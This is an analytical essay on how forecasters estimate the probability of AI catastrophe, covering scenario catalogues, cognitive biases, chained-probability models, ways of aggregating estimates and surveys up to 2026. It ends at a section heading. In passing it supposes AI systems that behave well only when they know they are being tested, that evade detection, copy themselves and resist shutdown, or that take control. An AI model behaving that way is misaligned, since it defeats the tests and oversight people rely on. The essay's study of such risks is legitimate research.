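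Other researchers have catalogued accounts of the larger disasters. RBC-Ukraine reports that they started with 3,184 documents and found only 58 that described at least one complete path to human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation or a permanent dystopia. These contained 95 paths, which the researchers sorted into eight families. In some, AI systems take control; in others, a few people use AI to rule everyone else, or AI makes human weapons and inventions more destructive. The catalogue probably grew out of *Solving the Right Problem*, a review by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute. That review excluded documents that only cite other people's accounts of how AI could cause such a disaster.

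The catalogue breaks each family into a sequence of events, so that people can argue about individual steps. Co-author Peter Slattery hopes this will help them notice early signs of danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also examines why safeguards, or attempts to recover, would fail at each point. That is the most useful question for a planner, because the answer may identify something she can fix. Like the catalogue, it describes how a catastrophe could happen, and it deliberately gives no estimate of how likely one is.

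Researchers can sometimes test a step in a scenario. In a 2024 study, experts at RAND played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to their plans. The study tested the models of that time, which are far weaker than those of 2026, so a planner who relied on the scenario would need to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

### What stories do to probabilities

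A detailed story can make an event seem more probable, even though every added detail makes the whole story less probable. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in experiments they published in 1983. In the best known, they described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. About 85% of the people they asked thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller. But all feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, so the first can't be more likely.

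Another of their experiments is closer to scenario planning. At a conference in Istanbul in July 1982, they asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and their average estimate was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. Their average estimate was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though a suspension following an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason.

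The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine. Stories of AI catastrophe have the same effect. Someone who gives extinction a very low probability may give a higher one to extinction through a virus designed by a stolen AI model, although that is only one way extinction could happen.

Writing several stories doesn't solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described asking experts on Canada and Japan to work through different ways those countries' futures might go. The probabilities they then gave these futures added up to more than 1, which can't be right if only one of them can happen. The open-minded experts, who had made better forecasts in his earlier research, were affected most. They could see how each story might come true, and raised its probability without lowering the others enough.

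A catalogue of 95 paths can lead to the same mistake. If a reader finds each path slightly plausible, gives it 1%, and treats the paths as independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99^95, or about 62%. To reach the forecaster's 2%, she would have to give each path only about 0.02%, and few people can tell 0.02% from 1% by intuition. The catalogue warns that the number of paths in a family doesn't indicate how probable the family is. *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026) makes a related point about the MIT researchers' survey of experts on 24 AI risks. The risk categories overlap and may affect one another, so their probabilities should not be added together.

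Some authors write such stories to persuade. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents several ways AI could kill almost everyone, in the hope of winning public support for preventing them. The paper is open about this aim and doesn't claim that the events are inevitable. But a reader who comes away more worried should check whether she has learned something about the world or only pictured the catastrophe more clearly.

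The bias can also go in the opposite direction. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed several major causes, people hardly noticed, and gave far too little probability to "all other problems". So a forecaster who has never thought about how AI could cause a catastrophe may underestimate the probability of one, and a good scenario would then make her estimate more accurate. Whether stories help or mislead depends partly on what the reader already believes, so it is unwise to rely on them without checking the total probabilities.

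A simple precaution is to ask for counts instead of percentages. When Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had suffered one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% made the same mistake. Counting people makes it easier to see that one group contains the other. A planner can do something similar by dividing 1,000 imagined futures among her scenarios, leaving some for futures she hasn't thought of.

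### Combining stories with forecasts

In a 2020 article in *Foreign Affairs*, J. Peter Scoblic and Tetlock proposed using scenarios and probability forecasts together. Scenario planners imagine distinct futures, and forecasters then answer short-term questions whose results would show which future is getting closer. Basing the questions on the scenarios keeps forecasters from working on precise questions that don't matter, and checking the scenarios against the results forces planners to notice when one is failing.

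In 2026 Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus turned this idea into a procedure, Integrated Strategic Forecasting. It has five steps:

1. The organisers agree with the decision-makers on the topic, the period and the purpose.
2. They write scenarios and break each into its driving forces and then into observable signals. They turn the signals into questions with definite answers, and keep those whose answers would be most useful.
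3. They arrange the questions on a map that connects each one to the signals and forces behind it.
4. As forecasts change, they feed the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios. A surprising result is a reason to re-examine the assumptions.
5. They brief the decision-makers on how the scenarios have changed, in time for the next round of planning, and start again.

Casper expects that by around Christmas 2026 anyone may be able to download a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a named test, a required score and a deadline would turn this prediction into a question for the second step, with a clear answer within months. The question would be worth asking because a government might speed up its cyber defences if the answer were yes.

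Combining stories with probabilities also shows where a small risk comes from. Suppose the forecaster gives her four futures these figures:

| Future | Probability | Chance of catastrophe in that future | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, small accidents first | 50% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Fast progress, small accidents first | 30% | 1% | 0.30% |
| Slow progress, no small accidents | 15% | 4% | 0.60% |
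| Fast progress, no small accidents | 5% | 21% | 1.05% |

The contributions add up to 2%, and more than half of that comes from the least likely future. If testers discovered that new models behave well only when they can tell they are being tested, she might raise the probability of that future from 5% to 20%. If the other probabilities shrank in proportion, her estimate of catastrophe would rise from 2% to 5%. She would have a reason for the change that her colleague could dispute, which is better than a vague feeling that things had got worse.

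The numbers in the last two columns still depend on her judgement about catastrophes nobody has seen. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the forecasts about accidents and tests, and reject the 21% just as they rejected the 2%. The method can make her estimates consistent with one another and show her when to revise them, but it can't give the sceptic a frequency or a theory to base them on.

The combination is easier to defend when the scenarios differ in what people do. MIT's experts gave 18 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, but only five when they assumed that governments and companies would adopt reasonable, cost-effective measures. The experts were considering smaller disasters than the forecaster was, but their opinions suggest how much difference a government's policies would make.

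### Asking underwriters to price a catastrophe

Insurers already estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. A US government programme on terrorism insurance described a hypothetical car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT that spread radioactive caesium-137 over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind. It asked insurers to estimate the property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers.

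*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this routinely for AI. One team would write detailed catastrophe scenarios, and insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would then combine the estimates, and the cycle would repeat. The two teams should work independently, presumably so that the writers' attachment to a story doesn't influence the estimates.

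The case for scenario planning starts from a problem that ordinary forecasting leaves out. An analyst can't give a probability to an event she hasn't imagined, and people tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round of scenario writing moves some catastrophes from the third group to the second, where underwriters can price them.

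They describe the losses with a model from insurance. If *N* catastrophes occur in a period of length *t*, and catastrophe *i* costs *Z*ᵢ, the total loss is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*_*N*.

In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at random but at a steady average rate, and their sizes are unrelated to how many there are. The average total loss is then the rate times the length of the period times the average cost. A catastrophe that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $500 billion adds $10 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who looked only at the last five years would have about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe, and would then put the expected loss at zero. Under the paper's assumptions, adding imagined events corrects this kind of error.

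Carpenter and colleagues think their process would also restrain pessimism, because underwriters can give an implausible story a low probability. But they recommend stories rich in causes and details, the same features that misled the professional forecasters in Istanbul. Working separately from the writers wouldn't protect the underwriters from a convincing story. The underwriters would be safer if they first estimated the probability of the broad outcome, then treated it as a ceiling for all the stories that lead to it.

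The Atlanta example also supports only part of the proposal. Under the instructions, insurers estimate how much they would lose if the bomb went off, without estimating how likely an attack is. They can estimate the damage from their records of buildings, businesses and workers near that street corner. They have no comparable records for estimating how likely an AI system is to escape control, which is what the forecaster and her critics disagree about.

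### Evidence that scenarios improve decisions

Most of the evidence is about how people think, not whether they decide better. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people give longer explanations of an event, with more concrete causes, when told it has certainly happened than when told it might happen. This supports the basic idea of a pre-mortem. In a 2010 study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, people who ran a pre-mortem on a plan for a flu epidemic lost more confidence in it than people who criticised it in other ways, which is an improvement only if they had been too confident.

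Shardul Phadnis and colleagues came closer to studying real decisions in field experiments published in 2015. Professionals who judged long-term investments tended to favour more flexible options after working with several scenarios. But flexibility usually costs something, and the researchers couldn't follow the investments for decades to find out whether it was worth the price.

There is even less evidence for the newer methods that combine scenarios with forecasts. Agachi and her co-authors call Integrated Strategic Forecasting exploratory, and Carpenter and colleagues support dark speculation with a mathematical model. Forecasting tournaments show that some people are good at answering short-term questions, but they don't show that governments make better decisions when those questions are attached to scenarios. An organisation could test this by giving some planning teams both scenarios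 and forecasts, giving others only one of the two, and comparing the teams' decisions a few years later. It could run the test on cyberattacks or chip supplies, where the results would be known soon enough to judge the decisions.

Who does the work may matter as much as the method. *Four decades of business scenarios*, a history by a veteran of the field, finds that scenarios influenced companies' decisions when the team that wrote them stayed together to act on the conclusions. The Belfer Center's researchers don't run an AI company or a government department, so others will have to act on their pre-mortem.

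## How forecasters arrive at a probability of AI catastrophe

Forecasters usually estimate the probability of AI catastrophe by starting from past cases, multiplying the probabilities of a chain of conditions, or combining several people's estimates. They use judgement at different points in each method, and their choices can change the result by a factor of a hundred.

### Starting from past cases

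Good forecasters often begin with a reference class and then adjust for what is unusual about the new case. Narayanan and Kapoor think no suitable class exists for AI. Freitas-Groff (2023) tried several in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. His starting estimates of the chance that a superhuman AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

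Most of that range comes from the choice of past cases. These are his weighted averages for a 50-year period:

| Past cases | What he measured | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a far more capable species | Share of other species that died out | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes extinction | 3.9% |
| Products such as cars, drugs and meat | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
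| Harm from AI systems so far | Chance of an incident that kills 8 billion people | 0.07% |
| Asteroids, biological weapons and similar threats | Chance of human extinction | 0.005% |

Even after choosing a type of precedent, a forecaster has to decide which cases to count. About half the species of large land animals died out soon after humans arrived, so the extinction frequency is 50% if humans are the only example of a highly intelligent species. Using the same extinction data, Freitas-Groff also counted all eight species of great ape, of which only humans did such damage, and the average fell to about 6%. Counting all 450 or so species of primate brought it down to 0.1%.

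The row for inventions has a different problem, because no invention has caused human extinction. To avoid an estimate of zero, he used a standard statistical assumption under which the estimated chance, after *n* harmless inventions, is 0.5/(*n* + 1). Seven harmless inventions would give about 6% and 81 would give 0.6%, so the result depends on which inventions are counted as separate and which as threatening. He acknowledges that it also depends heavily on the starting assumption.

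Critics call this "reference-class tennis", since each side can keep offering examples that suit it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and rightly adds that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate needs. Someone who gives AI a high chance of causing extinction is probably thinking of what humans did to other animals, while someone who gives it a tiny chance may be thinking of asteroids. Counting past cases can't settle which comparison fits AI better.

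### Multiplying along a chain of conditions

A forecaster can instead list what would have to happen before a catastrophe and estimate each step. The best-known example is from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered six conditions, all by 2070:

1. People can build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make plans and understand how power works.
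2. There are strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential, which is how he defines an existential catastrophe.

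He gave the first four steps 65%, 80%, 40% and 65%, according to Hadshar. Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so we can multiply them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 ≈ 0.135.

That is a chance of about 14% of reaching step 4. His overall estimate was about 5%, which implies about 37% for the last two steps together. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual figures are enough to produce an increase of this size. Raising the first four to 77%, 95%, 48% and 77% would double the result, and few people could say with confidence that the third figure should be 40% rather than 48%.

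Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable" and cared more about the arguments than the number. The chain helps two people find where they disagree. If a sceptic and a worried colleague both accept steps 1 to 4, they can stop arguing about whether the technology is possible and discuss whether people could regain control of it.

Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can give too low a risk of catastrophe for two reasons. First, the chain describes only one kind of disaster. It leaves out people who deliberately use AI to kill, for example, so the total risk is higher than the chain's even if every step is right. Second, a forecaster may divide the story into too many steps. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%. If the five extra steps would almost certainly follow from the others, 80% is too low for them, even though it feels generous.

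### Uncertainty about the steps

Forecasters are usually also unsure about each step. Bates, who has a background in health economics, argued in a 2022 essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, that this uncertainty should greatly lower the estimate. He surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using steps much like Carlsmith's but assuming that somebody builds AGI. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI causes a catastrophe.

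Bates then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiply the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. A single low answer makes the product much smaller. Four steps at 60% followed by one at 10% give about 1.3%, and later steps can't raise that because no probability exceeds 100%. The geometric mean of the 5,000 results (the 5,000th root of their product) was about 1.6%. About half the simulated futures had a risk below 3%, while about 5% had a risk of 50% or more.

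But most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the kind of average he used. Suppose AI is equally likely to carry a risk of 0.1% or 20%. In 1,000 cases of each, we would expect one catastrophe in the first group and 200 in the second, or about 10% overall. The geometric mean of 0.1% and 20% is 1.4%, but a planner calculating expected value needs the 10%. When a computer draws the probability of each step independently, the ordinary average of the results should stay close to the product of the average answers, so including uncertainty doesn't by itself lower the average risk.

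Bates accepts that people could dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds. His better argument is that an average may not describe any future we could actually be in. If the risk is either very low or very high, it is worth the effort to find out which. He thinks the most informative question is whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts gave a 76% chance that such an AI would end up disempowering humanity, compared with 57% for the whole group.

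His simulation also treats the steps as independent, and he admits that it is "incredibly brittle" when they are not. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of happening. If the two chances are independent, the average probability that both steps happen is 25%. If the chances are always both high or both low, it is 41%, the average of 1% and 81%. An AI that is hard to align with human intentions may well be hard to contain too, so a forecaster who ignores the connection will probably underestimate the risk.

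### Combining several people's estimates

The choice of average also matters when a survey combines different people's answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, for example, the worried group estimated a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptical group estimated 0.12%.

The combined probability depends on how those two figures are averaged. Their ordinary average is about 10%, but many forecasters would use the geometric mean of the odds instead. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so they are 0.25 for the worried group and about 0.0012 for the sceptics. Their geometric mean is about 0.017, which is a probability of 1.7%.

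The argument for using odds is that differences between small probabilities hardly affect an ordinary average. A sceptic who moves from 0.1% to 0.001% lowers her estimate a hundredfold, but barely changes an average that includes somebody at 20%. But using odds also gives extremely confident forecasters great influence. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used a geometric mean to combine estimates of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for a biological or chemical accident into 2.6%. If a fourth forecaster had said one in a million, the result would have fallen to about 0.2%, while the ordinary average would have fallen only from 4.3% to 3.2%.

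A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Bates changed answers of 0% to 1%, and Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest figure. Even so, averaging Freitas-Groff's reference classes gives 3.75% with one kind of average and about 0.03% with the other.

Large surveys usually report the median, the middle answer, because a few extreme answers can't move it. For the same reason, the median doesn't reflect how extreme those answers are. If five experts answer 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 20% and 50%, the median is 2% and the ordinary average is 14.5%. If the two highest answers had been 3% and 4%, the median would still be 2%. The forecaster's own 2% is a median. If she thinks each expert on the panel is equally likely to be right, she should base her decision on the ordinary average, which may be much higher.

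### Why a very low number needs a very reliable argument

Suppose a scientist calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the probability if the calculation is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

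If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, then

P(*X*) = 10^(−9) × 0.999 + 10^(−3) × 10^(−3) ≈ 10^(−6).

The risk is now about one in a million, a thousand times the scientist's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that she made a mistake.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. By one estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The error could be in the general theory, how the scientist applies it, or the arithmetic. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Hospitals make dosing errors about 1% to 2% of the time, although they have every reason to be careful.

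*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk at Oxford in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10^(−40) that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Even if there were only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the physics was wrong, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10^(−24), which is 10 quadrillion times larger. The collider could still be perfectly safe, but we can learn very little about how safe it is from the exponent in Mangano's figure.

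One objection is that a flawed argument might just as easily have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues reply that this is true of ordinary estimates, but when an estimate is as low as one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no risk could ever be judged acceptably small. Having several independent arguments reduces this problem. If two of them each put the risk at one in a billion, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk in that case is still 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. This only works if the arguments are independent, and two sceptics' arguments are not independent if both assume that people can always switch an AI off.

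This correction hardly affects the forecaster's 2%, because adding one in a million makes no practical difference, but it matters for the most confident optimists. In 2022 the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2030 at one in a million. If there was a 1% chance that their reasoning was badly wrong, and a 1 in 1,000 risk in that case, their estimate should have been about 1 in 90,000. The 1 in 1,000 figure is itself a judgment that no data could settle.

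### When a tiny probability is reasonable

People can take this argument too far and refuse to give any disaster a probability below 1%. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* criticises those who reject each particular story of AI extinction but still give extinction in general a 1% or 5% chance. The chance that 20 tossed coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. If an AI catastrophe would require dozens of separate things to go wrong, its probability might be that small.

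The essay adds that large systems often have thresholds. As links are added to a big random network, the probability that some route visits every point exactly once rises from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of link counts. Anyone who assigns a moderate probability to every complicated question will misjudge such systems.

The coin example shows that a low number isn't necessarily arrogant, but the calculation assumes ordinary coins and independent tosses. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody has supplied two-headed coins, the chance of 20 heads is about 1 in 1,000, and so is the chance of 40. Similarly, adding steps to the path to catastrophe doesn't make it much less likely if one cause could bring about all of them. A sufficiently capable AI might be such a cause, since the abilities that would let it avoid detection might also help it copy itself and resist a shutdown.

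From the New World anticipates part of this reply. It holds that a critic of a well-supported model should produce contrary evidence or a definite flaw, because saying that the model might be wrong is too easy. That is reasonable when people have tested the model, as they have with coins, but no one has a tested model of how humans would lose control of advanced AI. A reader of the essay also explained that she reached her low figure by adding up the probabilities of several specific scenarios, not by refusing to say zero.

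### How the main estimates were made

The Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They worked in teams, revised their forecasts in four stages, and could win prizes for explaining their reasoning well in writing. The superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was 12%. Some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts can now be checked against what happened, but it will be decades before the AI catastrophe forecasts can be.

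The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for the long-term questions they rewarded people who accurately predicted the other participants' answers. Those who did this best tended to give lower risks. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 3% for 2100, but that was only five people. Hadshar also warns that superforecasters are a small group who talk to one another a lot, so their skill at predicting one another's answers may be weak evidence that they are right about AI.

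The superforecasters were optimistic partly because they doubted that AGI would arrive. In a follow-up survey, their median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% when they assumed AGI by 2070. Someone who held both views could give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, so the overall figure would not suit a reader who thinks AGI by then is much more likely. Although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI one, both they and the experts still gave AI the largest share when asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among risks to humanity.

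In LEAP's ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under different assumed rates of progress. The median was 2% in the slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and 10% in the rapid one, where by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a disaster killed a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters thought a smaller disaster by 2050 even more likely than the experts did, at 70%, while members of the public put the chance at 35%.

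MIT's survey of 272 experts used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. It had three rounds in late 2025, and the results came out in June 2026. For each of 24 risks, the experts spread their probabilities over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The published figures are averages, which a few very worried experts can raise more easily than the medians LEAP uses. The highest probability of catastrophe was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, as Scribner reports. The figure for false information was 12.8%, which is easier to understand given that the study counts the collapse of democratic norms as a possible catastrophe.

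The newest forecasts come from AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) asks leading models every week to estimate the chance of various disasters. Each model searches the web and submits a probability with its reasons. On 10 September 2026, the median estimate from the four models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5) was a 6% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The estimates ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

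The institute takes these forecasts seriously mainly because a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. That is good evidence of how well models forecast questions whose answers can be checked, but weaker evidence of how well they forecast a catastrophe in 2050. The four models' forecasts are also far from independent, because OpenAI made two of the models, Anthropic made the other two, and all four can find human experts' published estimates online.

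| Forecast | Date | Outcome | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters | June–October 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050, 2.13% by 2100 | Hadshar |
| Persuasion Tournament, AI experts | June–October 2022 | Same | 0.35% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 12% by 2100 | Hadshar |
| LEAP experts, overall | May–June 2026 | Same | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
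| LEAP experts, slow progress | May–June 2026 | Same | 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050, 2% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | May–June 2026 | Same | 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050, 10% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, smaller disaster | May–June 2026 | AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
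| Delphi study, 272 experts | Late 2025, published June 2026 | For example, a million deaths, $100 billion of losses or the collapse of democratic norms | Above 10% by 2030 for each of 18 risks | MIT |
| AIRO, four AI models | 10 September 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills everyone | More than 10% within a decade | His own statement |
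| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | "Doom", undefined | 10% to 20%, no date | Scribner |

The four overall estimates of the probability that a tenth of humanity will die by 2050 are 0.73%, 2%, 5% and 6%. In the earlier invented example, safeguards were worth their cost if the risk was above about 3.2%, so the forecaster would reject them if she used the LEAP figure and buy them if she used AIRO's. The 2022 and 2026 estimates came from different groups of experts, and only 30 AI experts answered the question in 2022, so the fall from 5% to 2% is weak evidence that experts became less worried.

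Estimates from before the tournament varied even more. In Hadshar's collection, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120 at 10%, and another author put the chance of extinction by the same year at 0.0005%. These early estimates are useful now mainly as a record of what people thought before modern AI systems existed.

### Individual estimates

The most quoted numbers come from individuals. Elon Musk has put the chance of doom at around 20%, while Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, says only that it is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", as Scribner reports.

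A list of famous people's estimates is a poor guide to what informed people think on average. The people on it were not given a common definition of catastrophe or a common time frame, and reporters are more likely to quote a striking number than an ordinary one. There can still be good reason to listen to individuals on the list, since a researcher inside an AI company may know about test results that a survey panel has never seen.

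Hubinger's figure of more than 10% for the death of everyone within a decade can be compared with the surveys because it specifies an outcome and a period. Even when they assume rapid progress, the LEAP experts give only 5% to the death of a tenth of humanity by 2050. So besides any disagreement about how fast AI will improve, he must think that powerful AI is more likely to turn against people than they do, or that people are less likely to stop it. The forecaster would learn more by asking him for his probabilities at each of Carlsmith's steps than by averaging his 10% with her 2%.

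## Whether very small probabilities can be trusted

The forecaster's 2% is the median of the percentages a panel of experts gave. If the researchers had asked for odds instead, such as "1 in 1,000", the answers might have been very different. In one experiment with members of the public, a similar change lowered the median estimate by a factor of 600,000.

### The wording experiment

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the experiment on 912 college graduates alongside its Persuasion Tournament. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The tournament's experts gave 6% and 3%, and its superforecasters gave 1% and 0.38%.

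The institute then tried a second method on people from the same sample. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

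The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that at least one of these sets of answers must be wrong by several factors of ten. He thinks the best explanation is anchoring, the tendency of people's guesses to stay close to a number they have just seen. In an earlier experiment, people who had watched a roulette wheel stop on a high number gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. The lightning example may have lowered the second set of answers in the same way, but asking for percentages may have raised the first set, because people mostly use percentages between 1 and 100 and switch to odds for anything rarer.

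The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which made the difference. To find out, it would need two more groups, one that saw the examples but answered in percentages and one that gave odds without seeing examples. It could also show people more common events, such as rolling a five with a die or dying in a car crash (a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100). If their answers rose a lot, the examples would be largely responsible.

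The examples may also have helped people think about their estimates. Someone who gives AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100 is treating that as 6,000 times as likely as her being killed by lightning. She might never have made that comparison, and might lower her estimate after making it. But a list of rare events contains no information about AI, so it gives her no reason to settle on 1 in 30 million.

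Many of the graduates probably had no probability in mind before somebody asked. In *Some notes on probability judgement*, Navarro (2025) makes a similar point about a YouGov survey in which people guessed that 21% of American adults are transgender, when the true figure is below 1%. She objects to reading the guess as a belief that one in five is transgender. If she is right, we can't conclude from the graduates' answers that they believed in a one-in-50 chance of extinction when they said 2%, or thought the risk was negligible when they said 1 in 30 million.

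### Whether experts have the same problem

Experts should be harder to sway, because many of them had thought about AI risk for years before the tournament and already had an estimate. Superforecasters should be too, because they work with probabilities constantly and are used to converting between percentages and odds. But nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with either group, and even a much weaker effect would matter. If asking for odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 600 instead of 600,000, their 3% would become 1 in 20,000.

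Having a number in advance also helps only if it has a better basis than a guess made while filling in a survey. titotal describes how a well-known thinker might guess 5% for some new danger, and how other people might then stay near that figure until it looks like the moderate position of a whole field. The experts would then give steady answers however the question was worded, even though they were all relying on one person's guess.

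Ignorance can push estimates up too. In another of titotal's examples, a man called Ed estimates the chance of a giant eruption at the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. Ed knows little about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that nothing will happen, so he says 5%. Geologists' figures imply about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high. He treated 5% as a neutral answer, but it was a strong claim about volcanoes.

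This kind of error can be much larger for a probability than for most quantities. Someone guessing Tanzania's population knows it is between a few thousand and a billion, which limits how wrong the guess can be. The probability of extinction has no such lower limit. In a survey titotal cites, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within about five years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

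The institute knew about the problem. In Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, it explained that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight once somebody asks about them. It planned to study such "micro-probabilities" in several ways:

- It would check whether good forecasters' answers contradict one another.
- It would ask them about simulated worlds in which the researchers know the true probabilities.
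- It would try asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, such as being struck by lightning.

Simulated worlds are the most promising of these ways to test forecasts of very small probabilities. If researchers build a world in which a disaster has a 1 in 100,000 chance, they can see whether forecasters say 1 in 100,000 or 1%. Checking for contradictions is less informative. The graduates' two median estimates for extinction from AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, were each lower than the corresponding median for extinction from any cause, as they should be, so both would pass this check.

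The institute doesn't seem to have published results from this programme. A year after the announcement, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, told Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures might be too high or too low.

Morris also mentions that some supporters of the precautionary principle say we should treat 0.000001% as if it were 0.001% if forecasters can't tell the two apart. Stan Pinsent, a reader, replied that people probably say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% more often than the reverse, because they rarely think about anything as unlikely as the smaller figure. He suggested asking for the order of magnitude first and then narrowing it down. His guess about the direction of the mistakes is plausible, and the simulated worlds could test it.

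### Why scores barely help

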